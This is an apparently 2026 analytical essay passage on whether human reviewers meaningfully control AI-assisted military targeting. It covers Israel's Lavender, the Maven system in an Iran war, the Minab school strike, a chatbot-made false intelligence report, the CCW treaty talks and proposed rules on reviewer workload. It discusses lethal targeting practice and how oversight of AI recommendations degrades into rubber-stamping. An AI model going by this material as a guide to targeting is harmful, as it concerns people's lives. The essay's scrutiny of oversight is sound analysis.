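In November 2023 the Israeli military explained on its website that its Gospel program produces targets quickly by making recommendations, which an analyst compares with his own identification. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until early 2023, told an Israeli newspaper that a system of this kind generated 100 targets a day during the 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before, and that the army attacked half of them. We can't assume the other half were refused, because the army may have run out of aircraft or time.

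Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats two of their main claims, that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender and that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. By the officers' account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. The army checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90 per cent of them correct and then gave general permission to use the lists. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

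At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes per name, it would take about 770 shifts. If the sample's 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there, and checking that they were male would have saved few of them.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system in question a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently, and require an individual assessment of expected civilian harm before a strike.

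The dispute is partly about what to call the software, but the more important disagreement is over what analysts did with its output. The military's description of its rules doesn't settle that, because an army can require an independent examination and still have officers who finish it in 20 seconds. The rules do suggest that officers could formally refuse. Abraham's sources complained of haste and of superiors who shouted for more targets, but not of a ban on declining them.

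One officer told Abraham that everyone there had lost people on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The machine "did it coldly", he said, and that made it easier. His remark gives some support to Heller's worry about angry soldiers. But it also suggests that the software helped grieving people keep approving strikes, so we cannot assume that it protected anyone from their anger.

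### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The American military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute, Maven searches data from satellites, drones, data brokers and social media for people and objects of interest, and it includes Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven can suggest targets, help rank ways to hit them and cut planning from hours or days to minutes.

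The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds.

That figure does not measure how long anyone had to decide. Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, said that fixed targets usually come from a list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. People then review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Nobody outside the military can say how rushed the reviewers were without knowing how many of them shared the work.

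The problem is probably worse later in a war, when the prepared list runs down and new targets keep appearing. Former officials told O'Connor that the software mostly did what its makers programmed it to do, and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up. According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. These are informed warnings, but they don't show that anyone in the Iran war wanted to decline a target and felt unable to.

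### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, at least 123 of them children, and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

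The school stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in public business listings, but the military still had the site on its target list.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed over the year. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who they said had missed the changes in the images and had either missed the public information or failed to enter it in the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not exchange information. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who also blamed staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline of Erfan's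 (2026) newsletter account, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than those findings, in which AI is one cause among several. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

These accounts are compatible if Maven took an out-of-date entry from a database and recommended it as a target. In that case AI repeated an old human mistake rather than inventing the military site, and people may have checked the recommendation less carefully because it came from Maven. This reconstruction is plausible but unconfirmed. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, although investigators had started work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

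Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, acknowledged that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets but insisted that humans approved the strike on an Iranian school, according to Particle News' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the final decision. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that in September the military had still not officially accepted responsibility for the strike, but that Central Command had tightened its procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence.

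If Cooper is right, at least one person, and probably several, could have declined this target, since officials would have removed the site from the list if anyone had identified it as a school. Software could also have compared old and new satellite images, but only if a suspicious reviewer asked for it, and a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to be suspicious. It is unclear whether anyone asked. The analyst who wrote the note apparently had better information, but it did not reach the people who could have stopped the strike.

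Reviewers plausibly also worked under pressure, given the staffing cuts and a thousand targets in a day. But there is better evidence that they lacked information, and nobody has described a reviewer who had doubts and gave in. Shany and Shereshevsky assume that the software identifies targets correctly. Minab shows how much their argument depends on that assumption, though it doesn't refute the argument.

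### The ship that almost nobody checked

The best-documented recent case of people stopping an operation based on AI's mistake comes from the Iran war. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that American forces prepared in the spring to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an intelligence report concluded that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on four anonymous people familiar with the episode, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

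Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells how an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, a format commanders are used to trusting, and circulated it.

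The analyst, who was in the best position to notice the mistake, did not catch it. Unnamed officials caught it shortly before the operation, when armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as reporting that they "dug deeper into the report" and found that AI had helped to produce it. CNN did not explain what made them look. They may have followed a routine check, or somebody may have had a hunch, and we would judge the system's safety very differently depending on which it was. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence about the manifest came from, did not respond to CNN's questions.

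The officials had the authority to call off the operation and used it, even though the force was already on its way. They also had time, because a boarding party, unlike most missiles, can turn back at the last minute. Unlike Orwell, they stopped because the report was wrong, and they might well have gone ahead if the ship had been carrying nuclear components.

Keating considers the analyst's mistake a textbook example of automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their information came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. The report's standard format probably made that worse for its readers. They might have asked for a second opinion if they had known that a chatbot had identified the cargo, but a normal-looking report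 gave them no particular reason to. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that different parts of the American military use different systems and safety procedures, and that there is no single standard for verifying information from AI.

### Petrov and Ramos

People who defend human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The computer indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then several more. Keating writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. The alarm was false, though Petrov said he had never been sure.

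Stanislav Petrov was supposed to rely on the computer under the protocol, and he had only minutes. But he had reasons to doubt it. Radar operators reported no missiles, the alert had passed its many checks suspiciously easily, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also believed his civilian education had helped, because his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep the logbook properly.

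Petrov had better conditions for doubt than an officer working through Lavender's list. An alarm that might start a nuclear war gets a person's full attention, and he had a second source of information that contradicted it. The officer had 20 seconds per name, dozens of names a day, and apparently little to check them against. Petrov's case shows that a person can use the option to refuse when conditions favor doubt, but it is weak evidence of what most people do in worse conditions. We also remember him because he was right, and if he had dismissed a real attack, people would often cite him as a reason to trust the computer.

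In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a decision he got wrong while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. They had been fighting for 20 hours and had taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

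Nobody forced Ramos to give that order, and no software recommended it. He could have refused, but everything he heard pointed to the same conclusion. Tired people who all expect an attack can make the same mistake, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor data and pointing out contradictions.

He still wants people to make the decision to kill in close ground combat, where he thinks software cannot judge intentions. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. His own story only weakly supports that conclusion, because it is about a human error that a machine might have prevented. It better supports his more limited claim that a machine should inform the decision without taking it over.

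### How armies make approval easier than refusal

An institution can make refusal rare without forbidding it, for example by setting a quota for targets. In an earlier +972 investigation, a former intelligence officer said that he and his colleagues felt judged by how many targets they generated. An analyst in that position can reject any target, but each rejection lowers the number he feels judged by.

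A quota puts less pressure on analysts to approve each target when they have more candidates to choose from. A unit that must approve 100 targets a day can reject only ten if the software offers 110, but 200 if it offers 300. Faster software could therefore give analysts more freedom to refuse, provided that commanders don't raise the quota as the supply grows and analysts have time to examine the extra candidates. Officers' accounts of superiors demanding more targets suggest that commanders in Gaza limited that freedom.

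Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army set fixed casualty thresholds, allowing strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter. On several occasions, they said, it allowed more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times, which reviewed military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed that day but maintained that its forces followed the law.

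A threshold for expected civilian deaths can protect civilians if cases above it go to a more senior officer, but officers can also come to treat it as an allowance. Suppose an officer expects a strike on a junior fighter to kill 12 civilians and thinks that is too many. Under the law on proportionality, he is supposed to weigh this particular harm against this particular advantage. But if his superiors have set the limit at 15, they seem to have done the weighing already, so he has to explain why he disagrees with them if he refuses the strike, and doesn't have to explain anything if he approves it.

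General permission to use a list has a similar effect. Once the army had accepted Lavender's names based on a sample, an officer who wanted to spend an hour investigating one name was not only delaying his colleagues but also questioning his superiors' decision.

A fast tempo adds to this by making delay look like failure. Refusing well usually takes longer than approving, because the reviewer has to find the contradiction, ask for another image or write down a reason. A commander who measures speed will therefore see a careful reviewer as slow, even if he never criticises a refusal.

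### The case for speed

Armies have good reasons to want speed, since one that takes an hour over each target may lose to one that takes a minute. A mobile missile launcher may fire and move within minutes, and the people its missiles kill matter as much as the people a hurried strike might kill by mistake. American officials also told CNN that they must not fall behind an opponent such as China in using AI.

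Machine assistance can also help people refuse. Albergotti argues that software was less likely than analysts to make the mistake at Minab, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Software does seem capable of this, but it only helps if somebody runs the search and the result reaches the reviewer. Assistance can give people more time for judgement too. If a planner has six hours to prepare a strike, and software cuts the research from five hours to ten minutes, she has nearly six hours to think about it instead of one.

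She may not get those hours, because her commander decides how to use them. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory, and O'Connor notes that Iran was still striking American forces almost nine months after the war began. Thousands of strikes may have achieved a lot without ending those attacks, but the war is a reason to doubt that approving more targets is always worth examining each one less carefully.

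The journalist Livingstone reports that Karen Gibson, a former Central Command intelligence chief, insists that a commander, "not a machine or a software engineer", will ultimately answer for a lethal strike. That gives commanders a reason to slow down when they have doubts, but less reason to do so over a lawful target, since they are unlikely to have to answer for hitting one.

In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) explains that under British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike might divide a coalition or turn local people against the force. Because questioning a lawful strike is an ordinary part of somebody's job, refusing one need not be an act of defiance. However, the policy adviser's reasons are strategic, and an operator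 who simply felt sorry for the target would still have to find her own way to say so.

### Missing refusals

A refusal to strike may be recorded only in a classified log, whereas a strike leaves a crater and sometimes leads to an inquiry. We know that Orwell chose not to shoot a man who was holding up his trousers because Orwell wrote about it. If an American reviewer spared 20 Iranian soldiers in March 2026 because they looked young, the public would probably never hear of it.

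The people who talk to journalists are not a random sample either. Officers who are troubled by what they did have more reason to speak than officers who found the checks adequate, while military spokesmen have an incentive to defend the checks. Anonymity protects sources from punishment but prevents outsiders from checking what they were in a position to see. The six officers' accounts in Abraham's investigation are good evidence that some people approved targets in seconds, but much weaker evidence of how often everyone else did.

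AI's effect is also hard to separate from that of policy, because the two multiply each other. Suppose analysts working by hand can identify 50 junior fighters a week, and software can identify 1,000. With a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike, the rules would allow up to 750 civilian deaths a week without the software and 15,000 with it. With a limit of one, they would allow up to 50 without it and 1,000 with it. The software raises the maximum twentyfold under either limit, and the higher limit raises it fifteenfold with or without the software. An investigator who knew only the number of deaths could not divide them neatly between the software and the people who set the limit.

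Anger makes the software's effect even harder to isolate. After 7 October, Israeli officers might have approved nearly every target even if human analysts had found them all, while the Americans who reviewed the list for Iran had suffered no comparable attack. To measure the software's effect, a researcher would have to compare units with similar orders and losses, some with the software and some without, and count the targets each declined. The armed forces may have the records to do this, but nobody outside them has been able to.

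## What should the law require, an option to refuse or protection for using it?

If the option to refuse is enough, lawmakers can treat autonomous weapons as a special problem and judge decision support systems by their accuracy and by how well armies follow the law when using them. Shany and Shereshevsky take roughly this position. If agency also requires freedom from pressure, an accurate system with a working "decline" button may still be unacceptable, and the law has to address pressure from shifts, queues and promotion reports. Such rules would cover autonomous weapons too, because a commander can also hurry or frighten the people who activate or may supervise them.

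Even a law that protected only the option to refuse would have to require that operators approve targets one at a time and know that they are approving an attack. It would also have to give them the authority to decline, which they would lose under a standing order to approve every target that passed legal review.

Armies would also adapt to the rules. If a treaty restricted autonomous weapons but ignored operators' working conditions, an army could have one tired person review a fast queue of recommendations and call the result decision support. If the treaty set strict staffing rules for decision support but left autonomous weapons unrestricted, the army could escape those rules by removing the operator. Protecting operators from pressure therefore also requires some restriction on autonomous weapons.

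### Humanity as a source of law

Shany and Shereshevsky look for a duty of human control in existing law, partly because they doubt that states will soon agree on a new treaty. They assume that the machine obeys the ordinary rules of targeting, so they cannot derive the duty from those rules. Wood (2025) does not make that assumption but reaches a similar conclusion about the principle of distinction. The principle limits when and where commanders may use autonomous weapons, but it cannot support a blanket ban because it governs uses of weapons rather than the weapons themselves.

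That leaves general principles such as the Martens clause, which is more than a century old and refers to "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that lawyers could use it to make up for the lack of any rule on autonomous weapons. They could also rely directly on "elementary considerations of humanity", which the International Court of Justice invoked in 1949. In either case, humanity would include the freedom to spare a lawful target.

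The Red Cross made a similar argument in 2009 in its guidance on civilians who take part in fighting. It said that the principles of humanity and military necessity require using the least harmful means, even against lawful targets. Important states and commentators rejected this. Shany and Shereshevsky think their argument is safer because nobody disputes that international humanitarian law permits attacks without requiring them. But that premise doesn't establish their conclusion, since a bank that is allowed but not required to call in a loan can let a computer decide when to do it.

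Shany and Shereshevsky also see a danger in deriving new duties from the principle of humanity, because governments can use the same method to derive new permissions from military necessity, for instance to attack a militant group's financial assets or to withhold consent to relief operations. They would therefore prefer states to write specific rules for autonomous weapons.

### The right to a dignified life

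They find more support in human rights law. The argument goes as follows:

1. The right to life includes a right to live with dignity.
2. A weapon that kills when nobody can choose otherwise offends against that dignity.
3. International humanitarian law does not address this aspect of dignity.
4. When both bodies of law apply, the more specific one takes priority if they conflict. In combat that is usually international humanitarian law, but human rights law can be the more specific one on matters that the law of war leaves out.
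5. Human rights law can therefore require human control, even on the battlefield.

The first step comes from Heyns, who helped draft a 2015 African Commission document on the right to life. The United Nations Human Rights Committee accepted his reading in General Comment 36, its interpretation of the right to life. The Committee added that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement "should not be developed and put into operation" unless their use has been shown to conform with that right. This puts the burden of proof on states that want the weapons, but the Committee did not decide whether any weapon could meet it.

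Shany and Shereshevsky also cite the Committee's words about "the central importance to human dignity of personal autonomy". Those words come from a paragraph on suicide and assisted dying and concern people's control over their own lives, so they are poor support for a soldier's control over another person's life.

The third step is the most doubtful. Shany and Shereshevsky compare dignity with privacy and data protection, where scholars turn to human rights law because international humanitarian law has few rules on them. But killing combatants is one of the main things international humanitarian law regulates. A military lawyer could reply that states wrote detailed rules on whom an army may kill and with what, and that a weapon that breaks none of them is lawful. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found no rule making a weapon's legality depend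 on specific authorisation.

Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge the other weaknesses. Lawyers have almost never applied human rights law to targeting decisions, and states may not accept the argument. The right to life also has limits, so a weapon that complied with the law much better than soldiers do might still be justified.

If the argument succeeds, it may commit its proponents to more than they intend, because an option that exists only formally is hard to defend under human rights law. Since 1979 the European Court of Human Rights has held that rights must be practical and effective rather than theoretical or illusory. Judges who took that approach would ask whether an operator with 20 seconds and a hostile commander could really have spared the man on her screen.

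Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that governments justify autonomous weapons in the legal reviews that Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. A government would have to show that the weapon improved compliance with the law enough to make up for the loss to humanity and dignity. The same review could examine how many recommendations an operator will receive and how long she will have for each. But each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result.

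### If the law requires no human decision

Jensen (2020), in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, surveys the views of states, scholars and campaigners and concludes that the law does not currently require a person to select and engage targets, because states have not agreed on such a rule. He wants states to keep developing weapons that use machine learning, which he thinks may comply with the law better and protect people in new ways. His companion article, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), describes a "complete lack of consensus on the requirement of human control".

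Shany and Shereshevsky also concede that no explicit rule exists, but they see a gap for general principles to fill. Jensen instead treats the absence of a rule as permission, which is the usual approach in a system where states are bound mainly by what they accept. The Martens clause is meant to stop people from assuming that whatever a treaty omits is allowed, but lawyers disagree about how much it can forbid by itself. Jensen has the better argument on the law as it stands.

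His conclusion still leaves operators some legal protection. Attackers must take feasible precautions to verify their targets. A commander who has forty reviewers available but assigns only one, with 20 seconds per name, has probably not done that. Existing law may already require commanders to give reviewers enough time to find out whether a building is a school, though it doesn't require time to consider sparing a soldier who everyone agrees is a lawful target.

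### A duty to exercise discretion

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, take another approach, based on administrative law. They see modern warfare as states exercising executive power over individuals. Officials who hold such power have a duty to use proper discretion, and Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that a state using autonomous weapons fails in that duty. They reject the usual choice between judging these weapons by their results and condemning them whatever their results.

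An English planning case shows how demanding a duty of this kind can be. In 1970 a court ruled for a company called Lavender and quashed a housing minister's decision to refuse it permission to extract minerals from farmland. The minister's policy was to refuse such applications if the agriculture minister objected. He had signed the decision and could have made a different one, but the judge found that the agriculture minister had in effect made it.

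By that standard, an operator who approves whatever the software recommends has not exercised discretion, even though she could have declined. The duty therefore fits the more demanding view of agency. It would also give grounds to object if a commander told her what to decide, or if recommendations came too fast for her to consider them.

The analogy fits less well with Shany and Shereshevsky's tolerance of whims. Officials have to decide for relevant reasons, so an operator who spared a driver out of boredom would have misused her discretion. The analogy is also limited because the mineral company could appeal and go to court, whereas an enemy soldier gets no hearing, and the law of war allows a commander to target him merely for belonging to the enemy's forces. Lieblich and Benvenisti have to show that a duty designed for officials governing people under their authority extends to enemy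 soldiers who are fighting back.

### Three years of talks and one verb

States have mostly negotiated over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that informal meetings began in 2014 and that the parties set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. The group decides by consensus. Its mandate from 2023 was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument without prejudging what kind it would be (CCW, 2025).

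The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), characterised an autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A decision support system whose user approves each attack falls outside that description. The talks have therefore separated the two technologies as Shany and Shereshevsky do, though the delegates may not share their reasons. A treaty that used this definition would not help an operator who receives too many recommendations.

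The draft described the human role as "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported in March 2026. "Control" fits the view that an option to refuse is enough, since someone who can stop an attack has some control over it however little she thinks. "Judgement" suggests that she should think, though not necessarily about each target. An officer can deliberate carefully before activating a weapon that, hours later, will kill people she has never seen. A law requiring "judgement" may therefore demand more deliberation than Shany and Shereshevsky do, while allowing someone to make the decision much earlier.

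The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that nearly 130 countries agreed to it. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it for delegates the following week, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with international law, and specifies how people exercise them. He said it also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, which goes beyond an option to refuse. He did not mention limits on workload or protection for people who decline.

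Several governments thought the text had become too weak. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, also reported that wording on human control and protection had been removed. Turkey wanted the remaining wording to require little. In a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control.

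Jensen's "complete lack of consensus" is out of date after the report, because states have now agreed on some requirement of judgement and control. But they agreed partly because each could interpret the wording in its own way. Russia told the same preparatory meeting that human control is important and that states should decide what form it takes. A government could meet that standard with an attentive reviewer for each target or with a general instruction given the day before.

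In comments on the July draft, the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the characterisation of the weapons "essential" and asked states to keep the prohibitions that followed. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have protected the man holding up his trousers from those weapons, but not from an operator who approved a machine's recommendation to target him. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the final text did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

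The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the halfway point. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which is openly critical of the outcome, describes how the proposal weakened during the week. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone.

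On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". It did not decide what the instrument will contain or whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. As of early December 2026, no treaty requires a human decision over each attack, and nobody has a mandate to negotiate one.

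Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would be free of the consensus rule and could include operators' working conditions. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States have little reason to join.

### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

American policy refers to human "judgment" but not "control". The Defense Department's 2012 directive required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lieblich and Benvenisti read this as a de facto moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, with a procedure for senior officials to approve exceptions. But the directive did not ban these weapons, and the 2023 revision kept the same standard.

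The phrase requires designers to make judgement possible, but it does not oblige a commander to give operators the time to exercise it. "Appropriate" does not specify how much judgement is needed, and judgement about whether to activate a weapon may be enough. Like the formal view, this standard does not take pressure into account, but it is weaker than Shany and Shereshevsky's position, which requires that someone be able to intervene during the engagement.

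In early 2026 these questions arose in a contract dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, a private AI company. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and the military's Maven software included Anthropic's model Claude.

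Anthropic set almost exactly the same limit as Shany and Shereshevsky. It ruled out fully autonomous weapons but had no general objection to its models helping people choose targets. The reason it gave was different: current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though it accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. A reliable enough model would remove that objection, but Shany and Shereshevsky's would remain even if the model never made a mistake.

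The department asked only for lawful uses, but if Jensen is right, those include attacks that no person has approved. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department straight after the dispute, and a term it published has a similar problem. The term prohibits using the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law or department policy requires human control. If the law doesn't require it, the protection depends on a policy that the department can rewrite.

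There is a good argument that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how an army fights, but it is less persuasive because governments have not decided. In the meantime, a supplier can use its contract to keep its product out of a weapon, but the army can buy another company's product. None of the disputed exceptions concerned how long an operator has to consider a target.

### Time, quotas and penalties

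An army could adopt rules on working conditions without waiting for an international agreement in Geneva. The simplest is a minimum review time, to address haste. The software could block approval until ten minutes after the operator opens the file, but let her decline at once. With 1,000 recommendations a day, ten minutes each comes to about 167 hours of work, or 21 eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish in under six hours. The army would therefore need about 20 more trained reviewers a day, or would have to carry out fewer strikes.

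Ten minutes is also long enough for a mobile missile launcher to fire and leave, so the rule would need an exception for urgent targets. Exceptions tend to grow, and somebody outside the headquarters would have to count how often commanders used this one. A timer also can't make operators think, because they could open the file and do something else until the time ran out.

A cap on the number of targets per shift would give operators time to examine doubtful ones. If the law only requires at least ten minutes per target, a manager can still schedule 48 in an eight-hour shift, and an operator who spends an hour on one falls behind. A cap of 30 would leave her three hours for such cases. During an enemy offensive, however, some targets would have to wait, and if one of them was a rocket crew firing at a town, people there could be killed in the meantime. A senior officer might be allowed to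 lift the cap for a few hours in his own name.

A ban on approval quotas seems less burdensome, because commanders can measure whether enemy fire has decreased instead of counting approved targets. But it is easy to evade, since a commander can pressure reviewers without setting a quota by reading out the day's total every evening. A better rule would withhold each reviewer's approval rate from anyone who writes promotion reports. Commanders would then find it harder to notice a reviewer who was careless or who declined everything because she opposed the war, so someone outside the chain of command would have to look for such cases.

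Protection from penalties is meant to make operators less afraid to refuse. It has to begin with legal authority to refuse, since soldiers can face punishment for disobeying lawful orders. It must also cover informal reprisals such as bad shifts and lost promotions. An army cannot keep a targeting reviewer who never approves anything in that role, but it could reassign her without loss of rank or pay.

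Even if an operator is protected from punishment for declining a target, her commander can pass it to a colleague. If each operator has an independent 5 per cent chance of declining, the colleague will approve it 95 times out of 100. The first operator has not approved the strike, which may satisfy the part of Shany and Shereshevsky's argument that concerns the attacker, but the man targeted is little safer. To give him a real chance, the rule would have to allow a declined target to be resubmitted only with new information or a superior's personal approval. Commanders will dislike this most when the target threatens their own troops.

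### Operators who have stopped looking

None of these rules does much about automation bias. Reviewers who trust the software may approve everything even when they have plenty of time and nothing to fear from refusing.

Recorded reasons could help if the army required them for approvals instead of refusals. Headquarters usually want an explanation for anything unusual, which in practice means refusals, so approving is easier. Requiring a short reason for each approval, and none for declining, would reverse that. It would also let an operator refuse when she can't explain why. This would add a minute or two of typing per target, and people might paste the same sentence every time or have an AI model write it. An approval form that asks what would have changed the reviewer's mind is harder for a person to fill in without checking the target, but no harder for a language model.

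A second reviewer helps little unless she works independently. Suppose each reviewer misses 40 per cent of the false targets. If neither sees the other's answers, both will miss 16 per cent. If the second sees the first one's approval and makes her own check only a quarter of the time, the figure rises to 34 per cent, and the army has nearly doubled its staff for little benefit. Independent review also makes mercy more likely if either reviewer can stop the strike. Two reviewers who each decline 5 per cent of lawful targets would together spare almost 10 per cent, which some commanders would consider a drawback.

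Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A targeting system could insert a false recommendation to strike a clinic, with a lock that prevents any real attack. If attentive reviewers catch 80 per cent of such errors, fewer than one in a hundred would miss three in a row. An inspector could therefore learn more from three planted errors than from hundreds of ordinary approvals, because even a careful reviewer might have given those approvals.

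The method has risks. Reviewers may mistake a real error for a test and give it little attention, although they should still decline it. A failure of the lock would be catastrophic. If commanders use the scores to decide promotions, reviewers may start to decline anything slightly odd, including some lawful attacks.

Planted errors also test only whether operators recognize mistakes, because a test needs a right answer. An army could insert an invented enemy soldier running half-dressed along a parapet, but marking operators down for shooting him would make mercy a duty. It could at most record how many operators spared him and whether fewer did so as the queue grew. Nobody has published such an experiment, though an army could run one in training at almost no risk.

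### Can rules reduce pressure?

An obvious objection is that no law can abolish an operator's fear, grief or loyalty to comrades. Civil aviation gives the objection some support. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots for abandoning a landing, yet the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, has found that crews abandon only about 3 per cent of the unstable approaches that their procedures tell them to break off. Pilots usually land, even though they have the authority and the means to abandon the approach and their own lives are at stake.

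That is a reason to doubt that a no-penalty rule would achieve much alone. It is a weaker objection to limits on time and workload, which don't rely on anyone's courage. European law normally limits lorry drivers to nine hours at the wheel a day and requires a 45-minute break after four and a half. These limits don't make drivers or their employers less keen to arrive, but they forbid driving for longer to get there sooner. Much of the pressure on a targeting reviewer also comes from her own army's decisions about staffing and promotion, which it can change even though it cannot control the enemy.

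Limits are harder to enforce in war than on a motorway because governments keep their targeting secret. A government that expects its opponent to ignore the limits will also hesitate to accept them. States that would not agree to the word "negotiate" are unlikely to sign a treaty that limits how many targets an officer may review in a given period. National rules and purchasing contracts are more realistic for now, though a government can suspend its own rules when a war goes badly.

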